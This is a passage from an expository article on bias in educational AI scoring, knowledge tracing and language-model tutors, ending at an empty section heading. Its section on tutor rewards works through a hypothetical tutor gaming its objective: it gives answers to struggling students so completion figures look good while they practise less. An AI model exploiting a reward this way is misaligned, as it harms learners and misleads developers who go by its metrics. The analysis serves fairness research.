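Replacing raters with a model also removes some variety. Twenty teachers have different quirks, which partly cancel out across 2,000 answers, but one model's quirks affect every label it writes. Those quirks can include prejudice. In a demonstration in *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), ChatGPT marked the same third-grade essay twice, with only the word "White" in the prompt changed to "Black", and gave the "White" student the higher score. One essay can't show how often this happens, but toolmakers can take the easy precaution of keeping students' details out of the marking prompt.

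Testing still requires human marks. If the model that marked the training data also marks the test data, it takes the place of the raters in the two-group example, and a small scorer trained on its marks can look perfect while copying all its errors.

### Preferences as labels

The labels that shape a language-model tutor are often the choices that raters make between pairs of replies in preference training. Developers commonly turn these choices into a reward for each reply, written r, using the formula

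P(rater prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

Suppose an English learner asks why a ringing bell goes silent in a vacuum. The tutor could ask her what could carry the shaking to her ear (reply A) or give a full and fluent explanation (reply B). If 70% of raters prefer B, its reward is higher than A's by ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and training pushes the tutor towards explaining.

The formula does not account for whether the student learned anything. Adults who already understand how sound works may prefer B because it is clear and complete, though A might better prepare her to explain the next case. Raters may also favour longer replies. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, human scores for one collection of essays had a correlation of 0.71 with word count. Longer essays often contain more, but if people judge tutors' replies similarly, the tutor will learn to write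 replies that are too long for an English learner to read easily.

Few people outside the company can judge how large this effect is in a particular tutor. The same doubt applies to another model's preferences when it does the comparing. A developer could give some students A and others B, then test them all the next day with a question about a bell under water. The test results would be better labels for teaching, but they take much longer to collect than clicks.

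### What each repair assumes

Developers can have people rate the physics and the language of each answer independently, as Feser and Tschisgale did, and then check whether answers with equal physics get lower scores when the language is weaker. WestEd, an education research organisation, describes a related method that uses an automatic index of African American English features in students' answers to check whether students who use those features lose marks. The index measures language without a rater having to judge it.

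Rating each construct separately helps only if the physics rating is sound. In the two-group example, the raters gave a physics rating of 0 to 100 students who deserved credit. A check that holds this rating constant compares those students with students who really don't understand the physics. The copying scorer gives all of them 0, so the check finds no penalty.

Blind rating, which removes the student's name, can make a large difference. The Danish study in *Assessments in Education* found that semi-blind assessment in mathematics at the end of high school narrowed the gender gap in university STEM degrees. Otten cites a university where anonymous grading raised women's grades relative to men's. But removing the name may not remove the bias, because an English learner's phrasing may reveal as much as her name does. Blind rating also stops a teacher who knows how she says "vibration" from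 using that knowledge.

A more ambitious repair is to have several raters mark the same answers and estimate each one's habits. A simple model for rater j's mark on answer i is

mark = uᵢ + sⱼ + dⱼgᵢ + error

where uᵢ is the answer's true quality, sⱼ is the rater's general severity, gᵢ is 1 if the answer is in learner English and 0 otherwise, and dⱼ is what the rater adds or takes away for learner English. Suppose Pat marks 0.1 points below Quentin on fluent answers and 0.4 below him on learner English. The difference between their dⱼ values must then be 0.3.

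But the data can't show how far either rater is from the correct mark. Pat may mark 0.3 too low and Quentin correctly, or Pat may mark 0.5 too low and Quentin 0.2 too low. Pat may even be fair and Quentin too generous. More marks from the same two people won't show which is true. The tool's makers therefore have to make an assumption, usually that the raters are right on average, which fails when all the raters share a bias.

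Later outcomes offer a check that doesn't depend on the raters. In the two-group example, the raters denied credit to 500 students in group A and 600 in group B. Suppose all 1,100 later do a practical task on sound that needs no writing, and the students who understand sound are the ones who succeed. Nobody from group A would succeed, but 100 of the 600 from group B (about 17%) would, which would reveal the bias that the raters' perfect agreement had hidden.

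A later task can reveal bias in the raters' scores only if it does not share that bias, so another written test marked by similar people would be useless. Developers also need later results from the students who were denied credit, and the denial must not have changed what those students learned. In the bell-jar program, the denial does affect learning, because a student who scores 0 repeats the lesson on vibration and may have improved by the time she takes the task. The groups must also be comparable. If English learners have had less physics teaching, those denied credit may do worse on the later task than other students denied credit, and their low results could hide the students whom the raters wrongly refused.

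## Choosing the input features

Even when every label is right, a developer must choose what information the model uses to predict the labels. The bell-jar scorer could use only the written answer, or it could also use the student's earlier scores, the time she spent on the question and the language she speaks at home. Such features cause bias in two main ways. A feature may measure different things in different students, or it may act as a proxy for group membership that the developer meant to exclude from the inputs.

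### What the tools take in

Older scorers of written answers use words and short sequences of letters as features. Newer ones mostly use embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and these carry associations from the model's training text. *Algorithmic Bias: On the Implicit Biases of Social Technology* (Johnson, 2020) describes a study by Caliskan and colleagues of word embeddings computed from 840 billion words of internet text. The embeddings linked typically male names with words for science and mathematics more than with words for art. A scorer that receives a student's name along with her answer could pick up this link, so developers have good reason to remove names first. Removing names won't hide that an answer was written by an English learner, though. Wang and colleagues' classifier could often detect this from the embeddings alone.

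Practice systems work mostly from whether each answer was right and how long it took, and some also count requests for hints. Response time means different things for different students. Suppose one student reads a physics word problem in 20 seconds and solves it in 40, while an English learner reads it in 50 seconds and solves it in 25. If the system treats anything over 70 seconds as a sign that a skill is shaky, it moves the first student on (60 seconds) and holds the English learner back (75 seconds), although she did the physics faster. Hint requests are ambiguous in the same way, since one student may want help with the physics and another may want the question reworded.

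Prediction tools tend to use the most input features. *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?* (Yu, Lee and Kizilcec, 2021) uses 58, built from the records of a large public university in the United States. They include high-school grades, entrance-test scores, major, part-time status and first-term grades. Four of the 58 are gender, underrepresented minority status, high financial need and being the first in the family to attend college. Yu and colleagues call these protected attributes, a term for traits that the law restricts as grounds for a decision.

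### Should group membership be a feature?

Researchers disagree about whether to use demographic data as input features. *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* (Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2020 survey of educational data mining by Paquette, Baker and colleagues. About half of the surveyed papers that analysed demographic data used them as predictors, and almost as many used them to check whether a model worked equally well for different groups.

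Baker and colleagues think that developers should use demographic data to check whether a model is fair, not as an input feature. Their main reason is that a teacher can respond to a warning that a student often misses school but can't do much with one based on her race. Machine-learning methods also give little weight to features that add nothing new, so including race can push out a correlated feature that the school could change, such as attendance. And since a student's race stays the same, part of the predicted risk would remain however much help the student got.

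Demographic features can also lead a model to reproduce bias in its labels. At a conference, researchers reported that adding a demographic variable improved their predictions of course grades, and when asked, they said the variable was race. Among students with identical assignment marks and participation, those from a historically disadvantaged group got lower course grades. The model had probably learned bias in the instructors' grading, and telling those instructors that the students were "at risk" would have done little to solve the problem.

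Relying heavily on demographics can also harm students from advantaged groups. A model that does so may rate a wealthy white boy as low-risk while he is failing his classes. Demographic categories are also crude. In Seattle, nearly 40% of students in the category "Black / African-American" speak a language other than English at home, and their needs may differ greatly from those of other students in the category.

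The argument about attendance has a weakness, though. Baker and colleagues use homelessness as an example of a feature that obscures the role of attendance, but leaving it out can distort that role more. Take 100 homeless students, 80 of whom attend poorly, and 100 housed students, 20 of whom do. Poor attendance lowers anyone's chance of graduating by 10 points, and homelessness lowers it by 20:

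| Chance of graduating | Good attendance | Poor attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Housed | 90% | 80% |
| Homeless | 70% | 60% |

A model without the homelessness feature compares all students with good attendance, 86% of whom graduate, with all students with poor attendance, 64% of whom graduate. Good attendance then appears to raise the graduation rate by 22 points, more than twice its real effect. A school that acted on this figure would expect too much from an attendance campaign and might overlook housing.

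### What happens when developers drop it

Yu and colleagues tested whether including protected attributes changes the performance and fairness of dropout predictions. They defined dropout as not returning the following autumn. By that definition, 16.9% of 93,457 campus students and 40.7% of 24,198 online students dropped out. They trained one set of models on all 58 features and another without the four protected attributes, then tested both on the students who had entered in 2018. Including the attributes made no difference to overall performance and made the predictions only marginally fairer.

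Other studies found different results. Baker and colleagues cite a study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which models that included race predicted college grades substantially better. An earlier study by Yu's group found the reverse for course grades and grade averages, and a 2022 study by Deho and colleagues found no benefit either way. Baker and colleagues suggest that the number of other features may explain some of this, because Yu's models had many more than Kleinberg's. If so, a school that has only grades and attendance loses more predictive accuracy by leaving out demographics than a university with 54 other features.

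Yu and colleagues still prefer to include demographic attributes, partly because leaving out race can be a way of ignoring the structural inequality behind the data. Baker and colleagues reply that a teacher who sees race among the reasons for a prediction may attribute it to the student's culture and ignore what the school is doing. That is plausible, but the misreading comes from displaying race, and a developer could use race in the calculation without listing it as a reason, though that would raise a problem of honesty. For tools that tell teachers why a student is at risk, Baker and colleagues have the better case when accuracy is the same with or without the attributes. Their advice still requires schools to collect demographic data, which are needed to check a model's results by group.

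### A course that stands in for a group

If a model performs equally well without a protected attribute, the attribute may be irrelevant, or the other features may already contain the same information. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (2025) found that deleting sensitive attributes barely changed the models' performance. Also removing gender's influence on the other features severely reduced performance on one dataset of school results, especially in mathematics. Much of the information the models used was apparently tied to gender and remained after the gender column was deleted.

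Consider a predictor of success in college physics that never receives group membership. Its only feature is whether a student took an advanced physics course at school. Of the takers, 70% succeed, and of the others, 50% do. In group A, 80% took the course, and in group B, 30% did. The average predictions are

- Group A: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%
- Group B: 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 50% = 56%

The course acts as a proxy. If students who took it succeed at the same rate in both groups, and so do students who didn't, the 10-point gap is accurate and the predictor is statistically unbiased. It may still be morally wrong to award places based on a course that many students in group B had no chance to take.

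But the same figures could hide a statistical bias as well. Suppose there are 1,000 students in each group, and 600 of those in group B went to schools that didn't offer the course:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Took the course | 800 (560 succeed) | 300 (210 succeed) |
| Could have taken it but didn't | 200 (60 succeed) | 100 (30 succeed) |
| Went to a school without it | 0 | 600 (360 succeed) |
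| Actual success rate | 62% | 60% |
| Average prediction | 66% | 56% |

The predictor turns a 2-point gap between the groups into a 10-point gap, even though its 50% prediction for non-takers matches the success rate of all 900 of them. The feature records "no" both for students who turned down a physics course and for students whose school didn't offer one. Turning down the course is a bad sign, but attending a school without one is much weaker evidence about a student.

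### The forced choice

Adding group membership would remove the distortion between the groups. The model would learn that 30% of non-takers in group A and 56% of those in group B succeed, and its average predictions would be 62% for group A and 60% for group B. But if the law or a moral rule forbids using the group, the developer must choose, as Danks and London describe, between a statistical bias from leaving the group out and a legal or moral bias from using it.

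The developer has to decide which standard matters more for the tool's purpose. A rule against using race mainly protects people from being judged as members of a group. That protection matters a great deal in admissions and perhaps less in deciding who gets an email about free tutoring.

Removing the proxies as well can make decisions less accurate. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who point out that withholding such variables often also withholds criteria relevant to the decision. They conclude that the only way to avoid systematically disadvantaging protected groups is to make all decisions less accurate.

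Developers can avoid this choice if they can add the right feature. In the physics example, the feature could record whether each student's school offered the course. Non-takers would then be given a 30% chance if their school offered it and a 60% chance if it didn't. The average predictions would be exactly right for both groups, and individual predictions would improve, without using group membership. Developers are forced to choose only when no such feature exists or nobody has recorded it.

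Some researchers try to keep a feature while weakening its link to a protected group. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a paper on lending, proposes reducing a feature's "proxy capacity" as an alternative to removing it. It distinguishes simple proxies, such as a postcode, from complex ones, which are sets of features linked to a group only in combination. A developer who checks features one at a time could miss a complex proxy. Other developers keep the protected attributes themselves. The student-success model in *Fairness Theatre* (2026) kept age, gender, funding source and first-generation status, partly because its developers expected postal code and first language to carry similar information.

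### Bias that nobody intended

No one in the physics example meant to disadvantage group B. Johnson argues that this is common, because bias can emerge from ordinary methods applied to ordinary patterns. In her example, a program uses people's age to predict whether they are good or bad with computers. To classify someone new, it finds the five people in its training data who are closest in age and gives the new person the label most of them have. If most of the older people in the data are bad with computers, the program will label a new older person that way too. Its code only compares ages and counts labels, with no rule about older people.

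Poor sampling or prejudiced labels could produce such data. Johnson is more interested in data that accurately record a pattern society has produced.

Deleting age doesn't help if another feature is closely correlated with it. Johnson imagines replacing age with trust in Fox News, a television channel whose median viewer was 65, and the program gives similar results. She calls this the Proxy Problem. *Varieties of Bias* develops a human counterpart through three rejections of a woman named Mary from graduate programmes in mathematics. One evaluator has written books arguing that women are worse at logic. Another sincerely believes in equality but finds Mary less suitable for reasons she can't explain. The third is a program trained on the careers of earlier students, and most of the successful ones were men. All three go from the fact that Mary is a woman to the conclusion that she is unsuitable,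 but only the first holds the stereotype as a belief.

Bias that nobody intended can still result from people's choices. Somebody picked age as the feature, and somebody decided that past careers were a good measure of suitability. But Johnson's argument shows that an investigator may find nothing by reading the code for a biased rule or asking the developers about their attitudes. The investigator has to examine the features together with the data.

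Johnson also sees a trade-off between avoiding proxies and judging accurately. A philosophy department that hires by publication record will disadvantage women, who wrote about 14–16% of the papers in one study of philosophy journals but made up about 25% of the faculty. If the department ignores publications, it loses evidence of what it normally counts as success. Johnson adds that the same unequal history has shaped this idea of success, so the standard for judging accuracy is itself open to question. She concludes that no purely algorithmic solution exists.

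### What makes a feature a proxy at all?

Many features in a student's record correlate at least slightly with race or gender, so correlation alone can't show which ones are troubling proxies. Johnson named this the "hard proxy problem" in a 2025 paper of that title. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2025) replied in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, which sorts the existing answers into three kinds. These differ on whether the advanced physics course is a troubling proxy.

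Prince and Schwarcz (2020) argue for a statistical test, under which a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected trait. Hellman gives their example of a life insurer that is barred from using genetic information, but whose algorithm uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims only because members tend to have the genes. By this test the physics course is not a proxy, because takers do better than non-takers within each group (70% against 30% in A, and 70% against 56% in B).

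Baker and colleagues make a similar distinction between proxies and mediating variables. A demographic factor influences a mediating variable, which itself affects the outcome. They think mediating variables may belong in a model even when demographics don't. A feature that passes this test still needs checking. In the physics example, the course has a real relation to success, but the predictor still exaggerated the gap fivefold.

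Johnson's own answer, as Hellman summarises it, is that a feature is a proxy when past discrimination against a group led, through a chain of causes, to the feature picking out the people it does. If group B's schools lack advanced physics because officials once underfunded them on racial grounds, the course is a proxy for race. On this view, the feature need not correlate with race today. Hellman objects that membership of the Facebook group probably wouldn't count as a proxy under this theory, since people with a genetic disease would seek each other's company even in a society that had never mistreated them.

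Under American constitutional law, discrimination depends on intent. In 1979, the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans for state jobs when 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court held that this was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had adopted the preference "because of" its effect on women. By that test, an algorithm's use of the physics course is not discrimination, and neither is its use of almost anything else it finds by itself.

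Hellman doesn't think the facts can show which answer is correct, because people use the word "proxy" in all three ways. She proposes that calling a feature a proxy for race, in the sense that matters, means that a decision based on it should require as much justification as one based on race. Such a decision may still be justified. Which features count as proxies depends on a theory of what discrimination is and why the law protects race and sex in particular. Hellman suspects that Johnson's theory also relies on such moral judgements, since Johnson tests it partly by asking which cases feel "morally dubious".

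This account seems the most useful for someone auditing a tool, though it gives no formula. It explains how two people can agree on every number in the physics table and still disagree about whether the course is a proxy. It also fits the feature that repaired the predictor, which is whether a student's school offered the course. Every student whose school lacked the course belongs to group B, so this feature identifies the group more reliably than the course does, but few people would want to restrict it for that reason.

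In *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, which concerns race in the United States, Kassam and Marino (2022) argue that equalising error rates or other measures between groups doesn't address racism as a social structure. They propose instead to judge an algorithm by whether its use worsens or reduces racial inequality. On their view, the same physics predictor could be discriminatory if a college used it to award places and beneficial if the state used it to decide which schools should get an advanced course. But a developer choosing features often doesn't know how a school will use the predictions. An inaccurate predictor could also pass this test, so an auditor would still have to compare the predictions with what students went on to do.

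## Choosing what the model optimises

After choosing the labels and features, developers have to decide what counts as a good fit. They usually minimise the average error over all the training examples, which gives each group influence in proportion to its share of those examples.

### The compromise depends on group size

The simplest possible model gives every student the same prediction. Suppose that after the bell-jar program's lesson, 80% of fluent students and 50% of English learners can answer a question about sound, and that 85% of the students are fluent. The single prediction with the smallest average squared error is the overall average:

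0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.755

Suppose 85% of students are fluent in English and 15% are English learners, and the fluent students average 30 points higher. Predicting the overall average for every student is then 4.5 points too low for fluent students and 25.5 points too high for English learners. Each group's error equals the difference between the groups multiplied by the other group's share (0.30 × 0.15 and 0.30 × 0.85), so the smaller group gets the larger error.

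A developer could weight the two groups equally and predict 0.65, which is off by 15 points for both. But the average squared error would then roughly double, from 0.011 to 0.023, so a developer who reports only average error has no reason to do this.

The model has to trade accuracy for one group against accuracy for the other only because it can't distinguish them. If its inputs showed which students had followed the lesson's vocabulary, it might predict 0.80 for one group and 0.50 for the other, which would fit both. Large models trained on many examples can often find signs of group membership themselves, so minimising average error does the most harm in simple models, small datasets, and tools whose inputs leave out whatever separates the groups.

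### When one model serves nobody well

Pooling data from different groups sometimes makes a model worse for every group. For example, a program might use long pauses to detect confusion. In one school, 80% of students who pause are confused. In another, where teachers encourage students to think before typing, only 20% are. If the developers train one detector on equal numbers of pauses from both schools, it learns that a pause means confusion half the time, which is useless in either school. Separate detectors would be right about 80% of the pauses in each school.

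In 2014, Jaclyn Ocumpaugh and colleagues reported on detectors of boredom, confusion, frustration and engaged concentration that they had built for urban, suburban and rural students. The detectors were generally more accurate for new students from the population they were trained on than for students from another population. Detectors trained on all three populations worked better across them than those trained on only one, though still not ideally.

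Later work suggests that the problem is often smaller. *Generalizability of Sensor-Free Affect Detection Models in a Longitudinal Dataset* (Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello, 2019) used data from 69,174 students who used an online mathematics platform for a school year. Detectors trained on one group did about as well on the others, and training a separate detector for each group helped only slightly. Training sets smaller than 1,500 gave unstable models, so small samples can make groups look more different than they are. However, the study grouped students by how they used the platform and by demographic features, so its result doesn't directly overturn the one from 2014.

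A more recent test found larger differences in a much smaller sample. Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity*, built emotion detectors for MATHia, a mathematics tutor made by Carnegie Learning. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The confusion detector reached 0.72 for boys and 0.62 for girls. It reached 0.55 for students who described themselves using a particular West African nationality and 0.66 for students who named another race or nationality. But the analysis covered only 95 students, and no more than 13 had described themselves as boys. Nasiar and colleagues treat the differences as reasons for a larger study, not as proof of bias.

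Splitting the data also means that each model is trained on fewer students. A developer with data from 70,000 students has enough to try it, but one with data from 95 can't reliably tell whether it helped.

### One practice quota for two kinds of learner

Practice systems also pool students when they decide how much practice is enough. The crudest system sets the same number of exercises for everyone. Suppose nobody has a skill at the start, and half the students have a 0.1 chance of learning it at each exercise while the other half have a 0.3 chance. A designer who assumes 0.2 for everyone calculates that the share of students still without the skill after n exercises is 0.8ⁿ. This share first drops below 5% at n = 14, so the designer assigns everyone 14 exercises.

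| | Slower students | Faster students |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of learning at each practice | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Without the skill after 14 practices | 0.9¹⁴ = 23% | 0.7¹⁴ = 0.7% |
| Practices needed to bring 95% to mastery | 29 | 9 |

The quota gives faster students five exercises too many and slower students fifteen too few. It is also wrong for the class as a whole. The designer expected 4.4% of all students to lack the skill after 14 practices, but about 12% do, because the average of two learning rates doesn't predict the average result.

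A more careful designer would work out the result for each half of the class and then average the two, which gives 22 practices. That does bring 95% of the class to mastery, but nearly all the students who fall short are slower learners, about 10% of whom still lack the skill. The 95% target applies to the class average and doesn't limit how the failures are split between faster and slower learners.

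### How knowledge tracing updates its estimate

Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in 1994, replaces the quota with an estimate that changes after every answer. It uses four numbers for each skill:

- L₀, the chance that a student has the skill before any practice
- T, the chance of learning it at each practice
- G, the chance of guessing correctly without it
- S, the chance of slipping, or answering wrongly despite having it

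Let p be the current estimate that the student has the skill, which starts at L₀. The program first revises p in the light of the answer to get q:

After a correct answer: q = p(1 − S) / [p(1 − S) + (1 − p)G]

After a wrong answer: q = pS / [pS + (1 − p)(1 − G)]

A correct answer can come from a student who has the skill and didn't slip, or from one who lacks it and guessed. The first formula gives the share that comes from students with the skill, and the second does the same for wrong answers. The program then allows for learning during the practice itself:

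New p = q + (1 − q)T

When p passes a mastery threshold, typically 0.95, the program stops giving practice on that skill.

The third formula gives every student the same credit for practising. If T is too high for a student, her estimate runs ahead of her knowledge. The table shows p for a student who starts without the skill and gives four correct answers in a row, with G and S both at 0.2:

| After correct answer | T = 0.1 | T = 0.2 | T = 0.3 |
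|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A program that uses the pooled rate of 0.2 moves her on after the fourth answer, but if her real rate is 0.1, she should get another question. Still, the columns are much closer together at the end than at the start because the answers gradually outweigh the assumption, a correction that a fixed quota lacks.

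### Simulated slow and fast learners

In *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2019) measured the gap that remains between slow and fast learners when a model decides who has mastered a skill. They simulated students whose chance of learning the skill at each practice was either 0.05 or 0.3, with guess and slip rates of 0.2. A single model fitted to an equal mix of the two groups had a learning rate of 0.096. When it declared mastery, 5.5% of the slow learners and 0.3% of the fast ones still lacked the skill. Getting a gap that small by giving every student the same number of exercises would have required about 46 unnecessary exercises per student on average. Using the correct learning rate for each group lowered the share who lacked the skill to 3.0% for slow learners but raised it to 2.0% for fast ones.

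They also tested a rule that stops practice after three correct answers in a row, which the ASSISTments platform has used. It left 10.3% of slow learners and 0.9% of fast ones without the skill. The rule doesn't rely on an estimated learning rate, which could be wrong, but it has a similar effect. Three lucky guesses in a row are rare (0.2³, or 0.8%), but a slow learner spends longer without the skill and so has more chances to make them. Requiring five correct answers in a row reduced the share of slow learners left without the skill to 0.4%, but gave both slow and fast learners about ten more exercises than they needed.

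Separate learning rates for slow and fast learners did not help when the model misrepresented how students learn. Bayesian knowledge tracing treats a skill as something a student either has or lacks. Doroudi and Brunskill simulated students who instead improved a little with each exercise, and fitted the usual model to their answers. The fitted models accounted for partly learned skills by setting the chance of a slip, a wrong answer from a student who has the skill, at 41% to 45%. With one model for all students, the program declared mastery when slow learners had a 49% chance of answering the next question correctly and fast learners had a 60% chance. With a separate model for each group, the figures were 45% and 56%, so the gap was still 11 percentage points.

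A third method, which assumes gradual learning and estimates each student's own rate during practice, brought both kinds to about 95%. This was an easy test because the simulated students learned in exactly the way the method assumes. On the original students, who each learned the skill all at once, it left almost nobody without the skill but gave slow learners 19 unnecessary exercises.

The "slow" and "fast" learners are simulated, and Doroudi and Brunskill offer them only as a possible stand-in for less and more advantaged students. The simulation doesn't show whether groups in a real school differ this much in learning rate.

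### Real students in a mathematics tutor

In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors*, Zambrano, Zhang and Baker (2024) tested how well MATHia predicted the next answer for 5,856 students in one American school district. Its Bayesian knowledge tracing performed almost equally well across student groups. The AUC was 0.790 for English learners and 0.780 for other students, and the AUC for every racial group they reported was within 0.013 of the overall 0.782. Carnegie Learning has spent more than twenty years adjusting MATHia's content to suit this method, so other products may do worse.

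AUC also misses the kind of error that pooling tends to cause, because it depends only on how a model ranks answers. If the model overestimated every English learner by the same five points, the AUC for that group would not change, but those students would cross the mastery threshold too early. In *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022) found that a model can look fair by AUC and still lead to unequal teaching.

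In *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, Stinar, Lee and colleagues analysed two years of MATHia data from 8,549 students. They classed about a quarter as "emerging readers", using a program that estimates reading ability from a student's first session. In 2021–22, the model predicted that emerging readers would get 70.8% of first answers right, but they got 68.7%. It predicted 75.2% for other students, who got 77.6%. The model therefore overestimated the weaker readers and underestimated the rest, each by about two points. The errors in 2022–23 were smaller but in the same directions.

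In 1994, Corbett and Anderson reported that their model overestimated below-average students, who then got less practice than they needed, and underestimated above-average ones. Stinar and colleagues describe MATHia's model as slightly biased against emerging readers because it predicts lower mastery for them. That is true if an unbiased model should make equal predictions across groups. Judged by accuracy, however, the model overestimates emerging readers on average, so the likely harm is that they move on too soon.

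Averages also hid large differences between skills. Predicted mastery was 26 points lower for emerging readers on applying exponents, but only 1 point lower on geometric transformations. Part of this may be due to reading rather than mathematics. A student who can apply an exponent but misreads the question gives a wrong answer, and a model that includes only mathematical skills can only register the error as weak mathematics or a slip. Stinar and colleagues suggest adding reading as a separately estimated skill, which would address the cause more directly than adjusting a threshold.

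Setting a mastery threshold means deciding how much to value covering more topics against learning each one well. Stinar and colleagues cite work by Prihar and colleagues in which students learned significantly more under a lower threshold, because they gained more from reaching extra topics than they lost by learning each one less well. A school that lowers the threshold for this reason should check which students lose out, since those who were already moving on too early would move on even sooner.

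### Better predictions and unequal gains

Newer systems use neural networks, which predict the next answer from the student's whole history and have no explicit estimate of mastery. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested four such networks on 15.9 million mathematics answers from the platform Eedi. All four predicted less well for students eligible for free school meals or similar support in the United Kingdom. The gap in AUC was 1.8 points for three of the networks and 2.3 points for the fourth, AKT, which was also the most accurate. When the researchers removed AKT's extra component, which represents the difficulty of each question, both the additional accuracy and the additional gap disappeared.

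Dang and colleagues conclude that the improvement came partly at the expense of disadvantaged students, which seems too strong. AKT's overall AUC was 4 to 5 points higher than the other models', and the gap between poorer students and their classmates widened by only half a point, so predictions for poorer students probably improved too, though by less. A school choosing between the models would have to decide whether it cares more about a smaller gap or better predictions for poorer students.

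The researchers tried two standard repairs that change the training. The first, reweighting, multiplies each example's error by

w = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

where g is the student's group and y is whether the answer was correct. If poorer students give fewer correct answers than their share of the data would suggest, each of their correct answers counts for more. The second repair trains another network to guess the student's group from the first network's internal numbers, and adjusts the first until the guesses fail. Neither narrowed the gap while keeping the model accurate. In the one run where the gap nearly vanished, on gender in data from the Open University, AUC fell from 0.839 to 0.711.

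Stinar and colleagues also found that reweighting had almost no effect on Bayesian knowledge tracing, probably because the model still uses a single set of four numbers per skill for all students. Changing how much each student counts can shift those numbers, but it can't give two groups different learning rates.

Estimating each student's learning rate avoids this problem without any record of the student's group. The method by Tschiatschek and colleagues starts with several possible rates and gives more weight to those that best explain the student's answers. For example, a student might start without the skill and be equally likely to have a rate of 0.1 or 0.3, with guessing and slipping still at 0.2. After four wrong answers in a row, the probability that her rate is 0.1 rises from 50% to about 66%, and the program can plan more practice for her. Tschiatschek and colleagues report that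 their method teaches more effectively and more equitably than the classical one. It still needs several answers to estimate a student's rate well, and it would misjudge a student whose wrong answers come from misreading.

A developer who changes models must also reset the mastery threshold. In *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026) point out that Bayesian knowledge tracing estimates whether a student has a skill, whereas neural models estimate whether the next answer will be correct. If students who have a skill still get one question in five wrong, an accurate neural model would never put their chance of a correct answer above 80%. A developer who carried over the 0.95 threshold could keep them practising indefinitely.

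### What a language-model tutor earns its reward for

Knowledge tracing is meant to estimate learning, but developers of language-model tutors often have easier measures available, such as users' ratings, time spent and tasks finished. Any company that trains tutoring behaviour into its models, as OpenAI planned to do with study mode, has to choose what to reward.

Ratings record what a student liked at the time, and when developers pool them, the largest group again has the most influence. Suppose a tutor can explain the silent bell in a few plain sentences or in a long, fluent paragraph. If 30% of students fluent in English and 80% of English learners prefer the plain version, and English learners supply 15% of the ratings, then only 37.5% of ratings favour it (0.85 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.80). Training on those ratings pushes the tutor towards the long version, unless the tutor learns to recognise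 from a student's writing which version she would prefer. Neither group's preference shows which version teaches more.

Optimising an AI tutor for engagement, measured in minutes or messages, can reward it for being hard to follow. A student who understands a topic after three messages scores lower than one who is still confused after twenty. An English learner may also take twice as long as a fluent reader to read the same reply, and a developer could mistake the extra time for interest when the cause is difficult wording.

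Task completion rewards a tutor for getting the homework done, and the quickest way is to give the answer. Developers can subtract something from the reward when the tutor does that, but a single penalty can affect two groups in opposite ways. Say that 80% of fluent students and 50% of English learners finish a problem when the tutor gives only hints, that 95% of both finish when it gives the answer, and that giving the answer costs 20 points:

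| Reward | Fluent students | English learners |
|---|---|---|
| Hints only | 80 | 50 |
| Giving the answer | 95 − 20 = 75 | 95 − 20 = 75 |

The tutor scores highest on its objective when it gives hints to fluent students and answers to English learners. It can learn to do this without being programmed to treat the groups differently and without a record of who is an English learner, because it only needs signs that a student is struggling with hints. The developer's charts would show English learners finishing more problems than their classmates (95% against 80%), even though they were getting less practice at solving them.

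These figures are invented, and there is little public evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether such objectives affect groups of real students differently. Researchers would need the tutor's reward, its conversations and the results of later tests taken without the tutor, all for the same students and broken down by group. Companies usually hold the reward and conversation data, while schools hold the test results. Given the findings on MATHia, reading ability is a sensible place to start, because a tutor that teaches through conversation requires far more reading than a page of equations.

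## Personalising a language-model tutor

A school that buys a ready-made tutor can't change its training, but it can usually influence what information the tutor receives about each student. Adding a few words, such as "low-income" or "English learner", can change the explanation a student gets for the same question.

### What a tutor knows about a student

A language model normally retains no information about a student between conversations. The tutoring software assembles a text each time, and the model responds to it. The text begins with the tutor's standing instructions, called the system prompt. The software may then add a profile with the student's grade, quiz results, home language or disability, and perhaps notes from earlier chats. The student's question comes last. Any part of this text can affect the reply, including details that an administrator copied over only because they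 were in the records.

Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) report in *Marked Pedagogies* that personalised learning systems typically use a student's current knowledge, behaviour and progress, but some also use gender, language background or motivation. Companies can now draw on databases that link test scores and attendance with race and family income, so a student's profile could contain details that no teacher chose to include.

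A model can also infer details about a student that nobody supplied. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which models did this from names, school postcodes and language. Mistakes in a student's writing are another clue. For example, "shaking can not go to ear" suggests that the writer is still learning English. Such clues don't always affect how a model grades work. When Siedahmed and colleagues removed features of African American English from mathematics answers, GPT-4o's scores for them hardly changed.

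### From ability to identity

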